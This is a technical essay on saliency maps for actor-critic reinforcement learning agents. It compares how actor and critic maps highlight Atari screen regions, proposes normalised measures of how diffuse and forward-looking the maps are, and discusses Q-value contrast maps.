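where s_o is the state without the object and a is the action the agent chose. To locate the objects, they slid a small picture of each type across the frame and looked for matches. Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they made these pictures by hand for each game. The method is cheap. Iyer and colleagues put the cost at two passes per object, but the original frame needs only one pass in total, so k objects require k + 1. Replacing Q with V in the formula gives a critic map, and replacing it with the chosen action's logit minus the average logit gives an actor map.

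Object maps are easier to read than patch maps, and they score the actor and critic on the same list of objects. But they can't show that an output depends on anything outside that list. For example, an object map won't mark the score display or a gap in a wall of bricks as salient unless someone has made a template for it. Object maps are therefore a poor way to test whether critics depend on more of the screen than actors do.

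Larger objects may also get higher scores simply because hiding them changes more pixels. *Attention Trajectories* lists size, colour and edges among the properties that can distort saliency maps. Comparing the actor's and critic's maps of the same frame avoids part of this problem, since both maps involve the same objects and the same changes to them.

### Signs and squares

The score w of Iyer and colleagues is positive when the agent's expected reward is higher with the object present and negative when it is lower. They call these "good" and "bad" objects. Greydanus and colleagues square their scores, which removes the sign, so an enemy about to destroy the agent's ship and an enemy about to earn it points could look identical on a critic map. Using V − V′ without squaring it keeps the sign for the critic. For the actor, the change has a single sign only when one action is considered at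 a time, because some logits rise while others fall.

Squaring also makes maps look more concentrated. A region with a third of the largest effect gets a ninth of the largest score and may be too faint to see. Dai and colleagues took the square root of the sum of squares, which keeps the original proportions. Someone who wants to know how diffuse a map is should use a score like theirs, or at least treat both maps the same way.

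### Memory of earlier frames

The method blurs only the current frame, so the LSTM's memory still comes from earlier frames in which the same region was sharp. If the agent can estimate the ball's position from those frames, blurring the ball may change the outputs very little. A low score can therefore mean either that a region doesn't matter or that the memory already contains what the region shows.

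This might affect critic maps more than actor maps. A wall of bricks changes slowly, so the memory could replace most of the information that a blur removes, and a critic might plausibly depend on such slow-changing features. Blurring the same region in the last ten or twenty frames and running the network through all of them would help check this, but it would take ten or twenty times as much computation.

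In a preliminary experiment on memory, Greydanus and colleagues shrank the LSTM's internal memory by 1% at each step and measured how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the change was largest just before the ball reached the paddle, while Space Invaders showed no clear pattern. As they note, the policy may be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment, so the result doesn't show that memory specifically matters more then.

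The xaitk-saliency code has two indexing errors. It pairs each frame with the agent's memory from one step too early, so the memory doesn't include the frame just before the blurred one. In its still image, it also overlays the saliency maps for frame 688 on frame 1070.

### The case for blurring over gradients

Greydanus and colleagues treat the blur score as an approximate derivative. For a small enough change, W Δh is close to the derivative of the logits in the direction from the original frame towards the blurred one. Moving in this direction always leads to a recognisable image, while following an ordinary gradient may not. They "hypothesize" that this is why their maps were easier to read than gradient maps.

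That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the direct evidence for it is a side-by-side picture of one Breakout frame and their impression of the videos. The two methods also use different quantities. In their notebook, the actor's gradient map multiplies the derivative of each logit by the logit and sums the results, which is equivalent to differentiating half the sum of the squared logits. The blur score sums the squared *changes* in the logits. Some of the difference between the two actor maps may come from this mismatch rather than from the blur. A fairer comparison would apply both methods to the same number, such as the chosen action's logit minus the average logit. This would be easy to do because Greydanus (2017) published the trained agents and code.

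They also trained agents to copy an expert whose next action was encoded in a few pixels at the top of the frame. The saliency maps clearly highlighted those pixels, which shows that blurring can find a region known to matter. But they report no gradient maps for those agents, so gradients might have found the pixels too. Chen and colleagues' results from hiding objects better support the preference for blurring over gradients, but that test involved neither blurred patches nor a critic's V, so we still don't know whether blurring gives better critic maps than gradients do.

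## Comparing an actor map with a critic map of the same frame

Critic maps are usually described as more diffuse and more forward-looking than actor maps. That description is based in large part on the videos of Greydanus and colleagues, but what they saw in those videos was more mixed.

### What the maps showed in three games

Greydanus and colleagues couldn't tell from ordinary video of Space Invaders whether the agent was aiming at particular aliens or firing into the crowd. The saliency maps suggested that it was aiming, because the actor's map marked the target before the critic's map did. The researchers read the critic's later mark as anticipation of the coming reward. Both maps also tended to mark the area above the ship, perhaps because it shows whether the ship has cover or a clear shot.

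Strong Breakout agents dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks. Greydanus and colleagues found that the critic's map was nearly blank in one frame but highlighted the far left of the wall 20 frames later, and continued to do so for the next 70 frames. They had expected possible tunnel sites to become salient early in the game and stay salient. The trained agent's actor map highlighted the ball and paddle.

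An xaitk-saliency rerun of the same trained agent mapped 601 frames, and holes in the wall again strongly affected the value output. But the ball and the area above the paddle seemed very important to both outputs, so it is only partly right to say that the actor depends on the ball and the critic on the wall. Because the rerun used the same agent, it can't show whether other Breakout agents would behave this way.

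The Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. While the agent lined up this shot, saliency was almost entirely on its own paddle. After the shot, saliency was entirely on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues note that neither paddle could affect the outcome by then. The ball was about to earn a point, which is a good reason for a critic to depend on it, but an actor had no reason to depend on anything. Their description doesn't separate the actor and critic maps, so the Pong result is weak evidence about how the two differ.

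### Changes during training

Greydanus and colleagues saved a copy of each agent every ten million frames during training and compared the copies' saliency maps. In Breakout, the critic's saliency was unfocused at first, then appeared in the upper left corner, where the agent tunnels through the bricks. The actor's map came to highlight the ball and paddle. In Space Invaders, half-trained agents fired upwards without aiming, and their maps centred on the shield in front of the ship. Later maps highlighted individual targets, including the valuable enemy ship at the top of the screen. The Pong maps changed little, shifting slightly towards the ball.

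They conclude that the regions most salient to the actor are generally "very different from those of the critic", but they do not quantify the difference. All the frames came from games played by fully trained agents. This gives every copy of the agent the same input, but an untrained agent would rarely reach a half-dug tunnel on its own, so its diffuse map may partly reflect an unfamiliar situation.

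*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* measured such changes in ten agents per algorithm, using the share of saliency on each type of object in 50 fixed frames. In Breakout, all the agents' saliency soon shifted from the bricks and the score display to the ball and paddle, before their scores noticeably improved. Actor-critic agents ended with about 20% of their saliency on the bricks. In DQN agents, which have only a critic, saliency shifted back to the bricks and ended at about 60% there.

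The gap may not mean that critics depend more on the wall, where the future points are. The paper attributes part of it to DQN's replay buffer, a store of past experience on which the agent keeps training. For the actor-critic agents, the paper measured saliency through the last layer that the actor and critic share, so these measurements can't show whether the critics depended on the bricks more than the actors did.

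### Observations that don't fit the description

In Space Invaders, the actor's map was the first to mark the next target. If either map was forward-looking there, it was the actor's. At the same moment, the critic's map marked an alien that the agent had just shot, which looks more like a record of the past than a forecast. (It could still be a forecast if the game hadn't yet added the points for that alien, but Greydanus and colleagues don't report when the points arrived.)

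The nearly blank critic map in Breakout fits poorly with both parts of the description. A blank map isn't diffuse, and once the critic's map became active, it concentrated on one part of the wall. Discounting doesn't explain the delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 20 frames further away still counts 82% as much, so a critic that could predict the tunnel should already have depended on that part of the wall. There may have been no sign yet that a tunnel was coming.

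Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, found evidence both for and against the usual description. They trained Atari agents with a built-in attention mechanism, which limits how much information each part of the frame can contribute. When they mapped the policy and value outputs separately by perturbation, their agent's value map covered paths the player might take in the longer term, which fits the usual description. But for an agent without attention, the *policy* map covered the area ahead of the player and the score display.

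Built-in attention maps can't establish which features the actor and critic each depend on. In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, the maps extended along possible future paths, but they feed a single LSTM that produces both the policy and the value. Mott and colleagues say their agents attend to the score because it matters for calculating value, one of the 46 claims Atrey and colleagues collected. *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) avoids the problem of the shared LSTM by giving an A3C agent separate attention maps for policy and value. However, an attention map shows which features a layer lets through, not how strongly the output depends on them.

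In *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks*, George (2021) applied the blurring method to the model of Mott and colleagues and drew actor and critic maps for Enduro. A way of measuring such maps would help more than additional pairs of them.

### Why brightness is a poor guide

In an overlay with blue for the actor and red for the critic, the relative brightness of the two colours depends heavily on choices unrelated to the agent. Comparing how much of the screen is red with how much is blue can therefore be misleading.

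The actor and critic scores are in different units. If a programmer multiplied every reward by 10 and the critic learned the new scale, the critic's scores would be 100 times as large, even if the agent played as before. The actor's score also depends on the number of actions. If a blur changes every logit by the same amount, the score is 50% higher with the six actions of Space Invaders than with the four of Breakout.

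To make both maps visible, Greydanus and colleagues multiplied them by different constants. These are the constants in their notebook, which compares the two methods on one Breakout frame:

| Type of map | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 1 | 15 |
| Perturbation map | 200 | 100 |

The constants therefore make the red 15 times as strong relative to the blue in the gradient picture, and half as strong in the perturbation picture. This is fine for making a readable picture, but it affects how diffuse each map looks. A larger constant makes faint regions visible, so the map seems to cover more of the screen. It can also push the strongest regions past the brightest colour a display can show, so they no longer stand out from moderately salient ones.

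The direction of the adjustment varies between studies. Rosynski and colleagues had to multiply the actor's gradients by 250 in Breakout, whereas Greydanus and colleagues boosted the critic's.

xaitk-saliency multiplies both maps by 255, which only works if each map already lies between 0 and 1. Putting the maps on the same range removes the units but, like the frame-by-frame rescaling discussed earlier, it can make a nearly blank map look active. The change in the Breakout critic's map is meaningful as long as both frames had the same constant.

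### Measuring how diffuse a map is

A fair comparison has to remove the units and treat both outputs alike. One could do it as follows, using the same blurs for both maps:

1. For each patch, record the change in V and the change in every logit.
2. Centre the logits by subtracting their average change, as in the corrected actor score.
3. Reduce the actor's changes to one number, such as the centred change in the chosen action's logit, and take absolute values for both outputs without squaring them.
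4. Divide each map by its total, so that its values add up to one.
5. Compute the effective area of each map, which is the number of equally salient patches that would have the same entropy.

If pᵢ is patch i's share of the total, then

effective area = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where patches with a share of zero contribute nothing to the sum. The result is 1 if all the saliency is on one patch. With the 256 patches of Greydanus and colleagues, it is 256 if the saliency is perfectly even.

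For example, suppose blurring four patches changes an output by 4, 2, 1 and 1. The shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, the entropy is 1.21, and the effective area is 3.4 patches. Squaring the changes gives 16, 4, 1 and 1, which reduces the effective area to 2.3 patches. The agent and the frame are the same, so the map looks more focused only because the changes were squared.

Squaring matters even more when there is a faint background. Suppose one patch has a change of 1 and each of the other 255 has a change of 0.01, perhaps from slight noise. The effective area is 97 patches without squaring and 1.3 with it. Both numbers are valid, so I would trust a difference between actor and critic only if it had the same direction with and without squaring.

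Step 3 matters because a score that combines several logits tends to be spread more evenly across patches than a score based on one number. Suppose every blur changed V and each of Breakout's four logits by independent random amounts from the same normal distribution, so that neither output depended on any patch more than another except by chance. The critic's effective area would be about 75% of the frame, and the actor's, computed from all four centred logits, would be about 91%. This bias makes actors look more diffuse, so it can't explain why people usually see more diffuse maps for critics, but it could hide a real difference.

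Normalising also hides how much the output changed in total. A nearly blank map still adds up to one, and its effective area may reflect little more than noise. The total change is therefore worth reporting alongside the effective area, for example as a multiple of how much that output normally varies during an episode. By this measure, the Breakout critic before the tunnel would have a low total, whatever its effective area.

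Two maps can have the same effective area and still highlight different parts of the frame. If the actor's shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125 and the critic's are the same numbers in reverse order, both effective areas are 3.4, but the correlation between the maps is −0.67. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compares agents' saliency maps with models of where human players look, using correlation and a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. Both measures would also work for comparing an actor map with a critic map.

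The comparison should cover many randomly chosen frames and several agents trained from different random seeds. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a thousand frames from one agent provide far fewer than a thousand independent observations. It's better to average the difference within each agent and then check whether the averages have the same sign. If there were no real difference, all the averages would have the same sign by chance one time in 16 with five agents, and one time in 512 with ten. Mapping 200 frames from each of ten agents would take about 514,000 passes through the network, roughly a third as many as the three original episodes required.

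Only Trumpp and colleagues appear to have measured spread for both outputs. They trained with five seeds per game, and their pixel counts are the best evidence that critic maps are diffuse. But unless each map is normalised first, a fixed threshold has the same problem as a display constant, because the count depends on the output's units. The count can also depend on the actor's confidence. A very confident actor has small gradients everywhere, so few pixels could exceed the threshold even if its map isn't concentrated.

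Resolution could also affect the count. An object covers about three times as many pixels in a 112 by 112 frame as in a 64 by 64 frame, so each pixel may have a smaller gradient even if the object matters just as much. Resolution can't fully explain the sharper actor maps, because the critic's maps and the actor's maps in the other network design stayed diffuse. Computing effective areas from the same gradients would show how much the threshold matters.

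### Measuring how far ahead a map points

"Forward-looking" could mean that saliency on an object predicts a later reward involving that object. This suggests a measure. Let x(o,t) be the share of a map that falls on object o at frame t, and let r(o,t) be the reward that the agent gets from that object at frame t, such as the points for shooting a particular alien. For each lag k, compute the correlation

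C(k) = corr[x(o,t), r(o,t + k)]

over all objects and frames. The lag with the highest correlation shows how far in advance the map best predicts the reward. If critic maps are more forward-looking, their best lag should be longer than that of actor maps.

Suppose an agent hits an alien at frame 100, and saliency on the alien peaks at frame 70 for the actor and frame 90 for the critic. The lags are then 30 and 10 frames. Greydanus and colleagues saw the actor's saliency peak first in Space Invaders, which is the opposite of what the usual description predicts. The calculation should also include negative lags, because a critic map that often highlights aliens after the agent has shot them would have a high correlation at those lags.

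Plotting C(k) for all lags can reveal timing differences that the best lag would hide. In a shooting game, the actor's output no longer needs to depend on a target once the shot is in the air, but the critic's estimate can depend on it until the points arrive. The critic's saliency might therefore start earlier than the actor's and still peak later. The best lag alone would miss the early start and suggest that the critic responds to the target later than the actor does.

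Some of the correlation will come from the game rather than the agent. The lowest aliens may be both the easiest to hit and the closest to the ship, so almost any map that marks objects near the ship would seem to predict rewards. To correct for this, one could randomly reassign each hit to another alien at a similar height and recompute the correlations. Only correlation above this baseline would be evidence that the agent anticipates a particular reward.

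The measure also requires that each reward can be tied to a specific object. It suits Space Invaders, and Breakout if each brick counts as an object, but not Pong, where every point involves the same ball. No published study seems to have measured this lag for either output, so the claim that critic maps are more forward-looking is still supported only by example frames.

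## Why a critic may depend on more of the screen and on later events

A critic's saliency map might cover more of the screen than an actor's, or highlight things that matter further in the future, for at least four possible reasons. The critic has to predict all future reward, whereas the actor only has to choose between actions. The critic may have learned shortcuts, such as estimating the return from the score display. It may have learned different features from the actor. Or the difference may be an artefact of how the maps are made. More than one of these explanations could be true of the same agent, but they differ in what would make the difference disappear.

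### What each output has to predict

A reward n steps away has a weight of γⁿ in the return. The weight falls to one half when

n = ln(1/2) / ln γ

which gives a half-life of 69 steps for the discount factor of 0.99 that Greydanus and colleagues used. Small changes in γ make a large difference:

| Discount factor | Half-life in steps | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.003% |
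| 0.99 | 69 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 90% |

If rewards arrive at a steady rate, the last column is also the share of V that comes from rewards more than 100 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.99, this share is over a third.

Distant rewards make the critic's map diffuse only if something visible now predicts them, as the remaining bricks do in Breakout. If those rewards arrive at the same rate whatever is on the screen, the critic can account for them by adding a constant, which doesn't make any pixel salient.

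Distant rewards matter for the actor too, because the advantages used to train it include all later rewards. But a reward that will come whichever action the agent takes adds the same amount to every Q-value, so it gives no reason to prefer one action over another. The actor only needs information about rewards that its current action can change.

The rewards that matter to the actor are not always the nearest ones. Suppose an agent will get 10 points in 20 steps whatever it does, and another 10 points in 100 steps if it goes left now. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first reward is worth 8.2 and the second 3.7, so Q is 8.2 for right and 3.7 higher for left. The critic has to account for both rewards, but only the later one affects the actor's choice. In this example, the actor's saliency map would reflect later events, on average, than the critic's.

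*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the actor's and critic's outputs depend on different information. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. It gets a higher reward for a correct decision than for a mistake, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. The right action depends only on whether the current part meets the specification. The value depends on how many parts are left, because an agent that always decides correctly earns the same reward for each of them. If a correct decision is worth 1 point and γ is 0.99, the value is 9.6 with ten parts left and 4.9 with five.

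So a perfect critic's map would cover the whole line, while a perfect actor's map would cover the current part and the specification. But the critic wouldn't need information about whether the current part is defective, and Garcin and colleagues point out that an agent couldn't choose the right action from the critic's information alone. A critic may therefore depend on more of the screen than the actor does and still lack a detail needed to choose the action.

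This may also explain why the actor's map marked the next target before the critic's map did in Space Invaders. While many aliens are left, blurring one should hardly change the expected total reward, since the agent can shoot another. But the position of the nearest alien can determine which way the ship should move. The critic's estimate might depend on that alien only once a shot is about to hit it.

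Of the four explanations, only the difference in targets gives a direct reason for critic maps both to be diffuse and to highlight parts of the screen relevant to later events. The difference follows from the definitions of the two outputs, but nobody seems to have tested this explanation by comparing maps of critics trained with different discount factors. If critics with discount half-lives of 7 and 693 steps had equally diffuse maps, and those maps highlighted regions relevant to equally distant events, distant rewards could not be the main cause.

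### Shortcuts to the return

A critic can also predict the return from things that don't affect which action is best. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from Ninja, a platform game in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal on the right. Ninja is one of the 16 Procgen games, which generate new levels automatically. Two Ninja levels start with essentially the same scene, apart from the colours and background patterns, and in both the agent should move right. But a PPO agent needed 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other, so the shorter level has the higher value.

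The opening frame doesn't show how long the level is, yet the agent, trained on 200 levels, predicted a higher value for the shorter one. Raileanu and Fergus conclude that it had learned to recognise levels by features such as the background. Such a critic could have a very diffuse map, since the background fills most of the screen, but it would not be forward-looking in any useful sense.

(The true difference in value is small. With the discount factor of 0.999 in their settings, the values are 9.76 and 9.51. How often the agent fails in each level may matter more than how long the level takes.)

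Their solution, DAAC (decoupled advantage actor-critic), uses two networks. One predicts V. The other chooses actions and also predicts the advantage, which provides a useful training signal without requiring the network to learn the length of each level. A second version, IDAAC, adds a penalty if another network can tell from the actor's features which of two frames came first in an episode. Raileanu and Fergus trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game, with ten random seeds, and tested them on the full range of levels. These are the average scores, with PPO set to 100:

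| Method | Training levels | Full range of levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, with a shared trunk | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG (phasic policy gradient) also has a separate value network, but periodically trains the actor's network to predict values as well. It did best on the training levels, while DAAC and IDAAC did best on the full range of levels. The scores of DAAC and IDAAC differ by much less than the variation between seeds, so IDAAC's extra penalty may have contributed little.

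Raileanu and Fergus also tested a version that kept the two networks separate but had the actor's network predict V instead of the advantage. This version did worse on new levels in most games, so separating the networks doesn't explain all of DAAC's better performance. Learning to predict V seems to encourage features that fail to transfer.

Raileanu and Fergus also found that PPO agents trained on more levels, up to 10,000, scored better on new levels but predicted values less accurately. They take this as support for their claim that accurate values come from memorising levels. But the number of levels could produce this correlation even if value prediction did no harm, because 10,000 levels are harder to memorise than 200 and more varied training should improve play anyway.

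They also ran something close to a perturbation test of the background. They took 1,000 frames from three games, gave each frame ten other backgrounds and measured how much the outputs changed. The values predicted by PPO and PPG changed more than the advantages predicted by DAAC and IDAAC, but values and advantages can differ in scale, so shortcuts may not explain all of this difference. The test was inconclusive for the policies because some Procgen actions have identical effects, so action probabilities can change a lot without changing behaviour.

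The score display is another potential shortcut, and the value map in Enduro highlighted it. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a simpler case where networks learned to predict the immediate reward from Atari frames. Blurring showed that the most consistently salient object was the ball in Breakout but the score display in Seaquest. The display changes whenever the agent scores, so a network can detect the reward there without learning anything about the gameplay. A critic has a harder task because it must predict future rewards from a display of past ones. But if a game unfolds in nearly the same way each time, a score of 2,000 may be a good sign of how much is left to earn.

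Actors can use the same shortcuts, though. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) reports that agents playing Sonic the Hedgehog had high saliency on the timer and scoreboard, as well as on clouds and background textures. An agent shown only the scoreboard still learned to reach the same training reward of 5,000, so its actor must have used the scoreboard to choose actions. If a level always unfolds in the same way, an agent can decide when to jump from the elapsed time alone.

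Covering the scoreboard during training raised scores on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The scoreboard had apparently made it easier for the networks to learn something that worked only in the training levels.

Atrey and colleagues found something similar in Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player. They reset the display to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down. All four changes affected the agent's total reward, usually because it died earlier. Since a critic doesn't choose actions, the actor must have depended on the display.

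Shortcuts such as the score and background make a critic's map more diffuse than an actor's only if the critic uses them more. That is plausible in Ninja, where the background predicts the return but the agent nearly always has to move right. It is less plausible in Sonic or Amidar. If the difference between the maps stayed the same after the score and background were made uninformative, these shortcuts could not be causing it.

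### Separate and shared features

Garcin and colleagues measured what actors and critics encode when they have separate networks. They used mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For PPO agents in Procgen, they compared the features of separate actor and critic networks with those of a shared trunk:

| Information in the features about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
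|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return that followed | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two successive frames | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two frames are successive | −96% | +324% |

The critic's features contained more information about the level and about how one frame leads to the next, while the actor's contained more about actions. This would roughly fit with critic maps being more diffuse and forward-looking. The same broad pattern appeared with two other algorithms, PPG and a variant of it.

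The second row fits less well, however. The separate actor's features contained 37% more information about the return than a shared trunk's did, almost as large an increase as the critic's, even though nothing in the actor's training required it to predict values.

Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the frames the agent saw. The critic's estimates affect the advantages that train the actor, and therefore which situations the agent encounters. With separate networks, those situations contained more information about the return. The actor's features captured about 90% of the available information in both designs, so the separate actor was no better at extracting it.

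The study measured the network's features, not which parts of the screen affect its outputs, which is what a saliency map shows. A layer can carry information about the return that has no effect on which action the agent chooses. The study therefore gives some reason to expect the actor's and critic's maps to differ, but it doesn't show that they do.

Separate features also can't explain the maps of Greydanus and colleagues, whose actor and critic shared every layer except the last. A shared trunk can make the maps more alike. The critic's training error shapes features that the actor also uses, so the actor may come to depend on the background or the score. If the trunk is too small to hold everything, each output may also lose details that it would have used. In Garcin and colleagues' tests, agents with separate networks still did better than agents with a shared trunk and four times as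 many parameters.

If different features are the main cause, the maps should differ much more with separate networks than with a shared trunk. If the difference is about the same in both, the output layers are enough to produce it. This comparison is fair only if the two kinds of agent play about equally well, which may be hard to arrange. Raileanu and Fergus cite earlier experiments in which simply separating the networks made training much worse, because the actor's own training signal is sparse and noisy, but Garcin and colleagues' PPO agents scored better with separate networks.

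### Critics with information that the actor lacks

Some researchers deliberately give the critic extra inputs. This is possible because the critic is only needed during training, when information may be available that the agent won't have later. It doesn't push the actor in the wrong direction on average, because subtracting an estimate b from the return has no effect on the average update if b doesn't depend on the action:

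Σ_a π(a|s) b ∇ln π(a|s) = b ∇Σ_a π(a|s) = 0

The probabilities always add up to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. A better estimate makes the individual updates less noisy without changing their average.

*Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) shows that the critic's extra input can be any signal that depends on the environment's state. Earlier methods usually gave the critic the full state. In the paper's experiments, carefully selected signals worked as well as the full state or better, so a critic doesn't necessarily benefit from seeing everything.

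*Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) applies the idea to language models. The state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the reward comes at the end. In one task, the model fills in a Sudoku grid one cell at a time, and the critic also sees the solved grid. In another, the critic sees three other attempts at the same problem and their rewards. The extra information must not depend on the token the critic is helping to judge, or the argument above fails. The solved grid meets this condition because it is fixed in advance, but feedback on the finished answer would not.

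In all four experiments, the critics with extra information predicted rewards more accurately than ordinary critics, and the models trained with them earned more reward. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where a critic without the solution has to infer whether a half-filled grid can still lead to a correct one.

These results show that information the actor lacks can improve value prediction, but not that this information is irrelevant to choosing an action. The solved grid would be very useful to a model choosing the next number, which is why the researchers withhold it. In an agent with such a critic, the two maps would differ partly because the outputs had different inputs. In the Atari agents, both outputs are computed from the same frame, so different inputs can't explain why their maps differ.

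### Differences that come from the maps themselves

Finally, the actor and critic may depend on similar parts of the screen even though their maps look different. Unequal display scaling can cause this, as described earlier, and so could two other problems.

An actor's confidence can shrink its gradients at every pixel. If the map is computed from the log-probability of the chosen action, the derivative with respect to that action's logit is 1 − π(a|s), so the gradients could be about 50 times smaller at a probability of 0.99 than at 0.5. The gradient of the critic's value estimate V has no such factor.

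This can't explain the maps of Greydanus and colleagues, who used logits. To check whether it affected the pixel counts of Trumpp and colleagues, one could group the frames by the probability of the chosen action. If the critic's map is more diffuse only in frames where the actor is nearly certain, the actor's confidence is probably the reason.

The other problem affects perturbation maps. Atrey and colleagues note that the network's output may not be well defined for the altered images, because the game could never produce them. The critic's estimate for a frame with a blurred patch may be wrong. Small errors of this kind across the whole frame would give the map a faint, even background, which can greatly increase its effective area.

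The actor's logits can also be wrong on altered frames, but subtracting the average change removes any error that is the same for every logit. V has no similar correction. This could plausibly make critic maps look more diffuse, but I know of no experiment that measures the effect.

One could test how much of the critic's saliency reflects its own error by changing the game instead of the picture. For example, one could remove an alien in the simulator, let the agent play on many times with and without it, and compare the average discounted returns. If V falls by 2 when the alien disappears but the average return falls by only 0.1, most of the alien's saliency reflects the critic's error. If the two changes agree for most objects, including distant ones, the diffuse map is probably accurate.

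### An experiment to separate the explanations

Three changes would help to tell the explanations apart: varying the discount factor, separating the networks and randomising the score display.

A test of how the discount factor affects the critic's map could keep a trained actor fixed, record its games and train new critics on the recordings, each with its own network, using discount factors of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. The actor's map would then be the same in all three cases, and any change in the critic's map would come from its target. This would be better than retraining whole agents with different discount factors, because an agent that ignores distant rewards would play differently and reach different situations.

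The other two changes do require new agents. Half would have a shared trunk and half separate networks. Within each half, some would train with the normal score display and others with random digits in every frame. Random digits are better than a blank or constant display because relying on them will cause errors in an output during training. Ten seeds for each combination would require 40 agents and 120 additional critics.

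All the maps would use the same frames and would be compared on the previous section's measures, effective area and the lag at which saliency best predicts reward. Normalising the scores is essential because, with a steady reward, V is ten times as large at a discount factor of 0.99 as at 0.9, so squared critic scores could differ by a factor of 100 for that reason alone.

If each explanation were the only correct one, the results should be roughly as follows:

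| Main cause | Lower discount factor for the critic | Separate networks | Random score display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different targets | The critic's map becomes less diffuse and its lag shorter | The maps differ about as much as before | The maps differ about as much as before |
| Shortcuts | No clear prediction | The actor may depend less on the display, while the critic still does | The critic's map loses the display and becomes less diffuse |
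| Different features | The critic's map may become less diffuse, because its features change too | The maps differ much more | Little change |
| Artefacts | Raw scores shrink, but the normalised map stays about the same | No consistent change | Little change outside the display |

A lower discount factor doesn't always make shortcuts less useful, so there is no clear way to predict their use from the discount factor. In the Ninja example, the values of the two levels differ by 0.25 with a discount factor of 0.999, by 1.8 with 0.99 and by 0.75 with 0.9, so recognising the level would reduce the critic's error most at 0.99.

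The random display also removes only one shortcut, so if the critic's map remained diffuse, the critic might still be using a timer or the background. Procgen would be a good place to check this because its backgrounds can vary without changing how the game works.

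## Explaining a difference in Q-value between two actions

The critic maps discussed so far mostly explain V. If a critic estimates Q-values, a saliency map of the difference between two actions' Q-values can help explain why an agent prefers one action to the other.

### What cancels in the difference

Suppose the agent chooses action a, and the foil is action b. Because Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) for every action,

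Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = [V(s) + A(s,a)] − [V(s) + A(s,b)] = A(s,a) − A(s,b)

The state value is part of both Q-values, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, along with anything else that changes every Q-value by the same amount.

To make a contrast map by perturbation, let s′ be the state with one region blurred. The region's score is

C = [Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)] − [Q(s′,a) − Q(s′,b)]

A positive score means that the region favours a over b, because blurring it reduces the lead of a. A blur that lowers both Q-values by 2 scores zero. Since a Q-network outputs the Q-values of all actions together, the contrast map requires no more passes than a map of one Q-value. For a gradient map, one backpropagates from the difference, which still takes a single backward pass. (With a dueling network, the difference also removes any common component of the raw advantages.)

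The subtraction has to come before taking absolute values or squares. Suppose brightening a pixel raises Q(s,a) at a rate of 3 and lowers Q(s,b) at the same rate. The difference Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) then changes at a rate of 6, but subtracting one map of absolute gradients from the other would give zero at that pixel.

The cancellation is algebra, so it holds for a network's estimates even if they are wrong. However, it is exact only when every Q-value changes by the same amount. If hiding the score display lowered every Q-value by 20%, the difference would also shrink by 20%, and the display would still appear faintly on the contrast map.

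The actor has a counterpart to this difference:

z(s,a) − z(s,b) = ln [π(a|s) / π(b|s)]

Subtracting one action's logit from another's cancels any shift common to both. A saliency map of this difference can be compared with a map of the critic's Q-value difference for the same two actions. This is a better test of whether the actor and critic depend on different parts of the screen than comparing an actor map with a V map, because V measures the value of the state rather than a difference between actions.

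The critic in the A3C agents of Greydanus and colleagues estimates only V, so it can't provide the Q-values this comparison needs. One could approximate a Q-value by taking the action in the simulator and adding the reward to the discounted V of the next state. This would work for the original frame, or after removing an object in the simulator itself, but not for a blurred frame, because no game state in the simulator corresponds to it.

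### Why a map of one Q-value resembles a map of V

For Seaquest, Wang and colleagues reported an average action gap of 0.04 and state value of 15. Suppose that, in a state with these values, blurring the oxygen bar would lower every Q-value by 1%, or about 0.15, and blurring a fish would lower only the best Q-value, by 0.04.

Removing the oxygen bar leaves the agent's preferred action the same and its margin almost unchanged, while removing the fish makes the agent indifferent between its two best actions. But squaring the changes in the best Q-value, as Greydanus and colleagues do for V, makes the oxygen bar (0.15/0.04)² ≈ 14 times as salient as the fish. Without squaring, it is still 3.75 times as salient. A V map would give the same scores for an agent that always takes the best action, since V is then the largest Q-value.

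The contrast map reverses the order and ranks the fish above the oxygen bar. Blurring the fish changes the difference in Q-value by 0.04, while blurring the oxygen bar changes it by 1% of that, or 0.0004.

These figures are averages, and the gap is presumably much larger at some moments, such as just before a collision. But they show why a saliency map of one Q-value probably reflects mostly how good the situation is. Huber and colleagues make a similar point about value-based agents in general.

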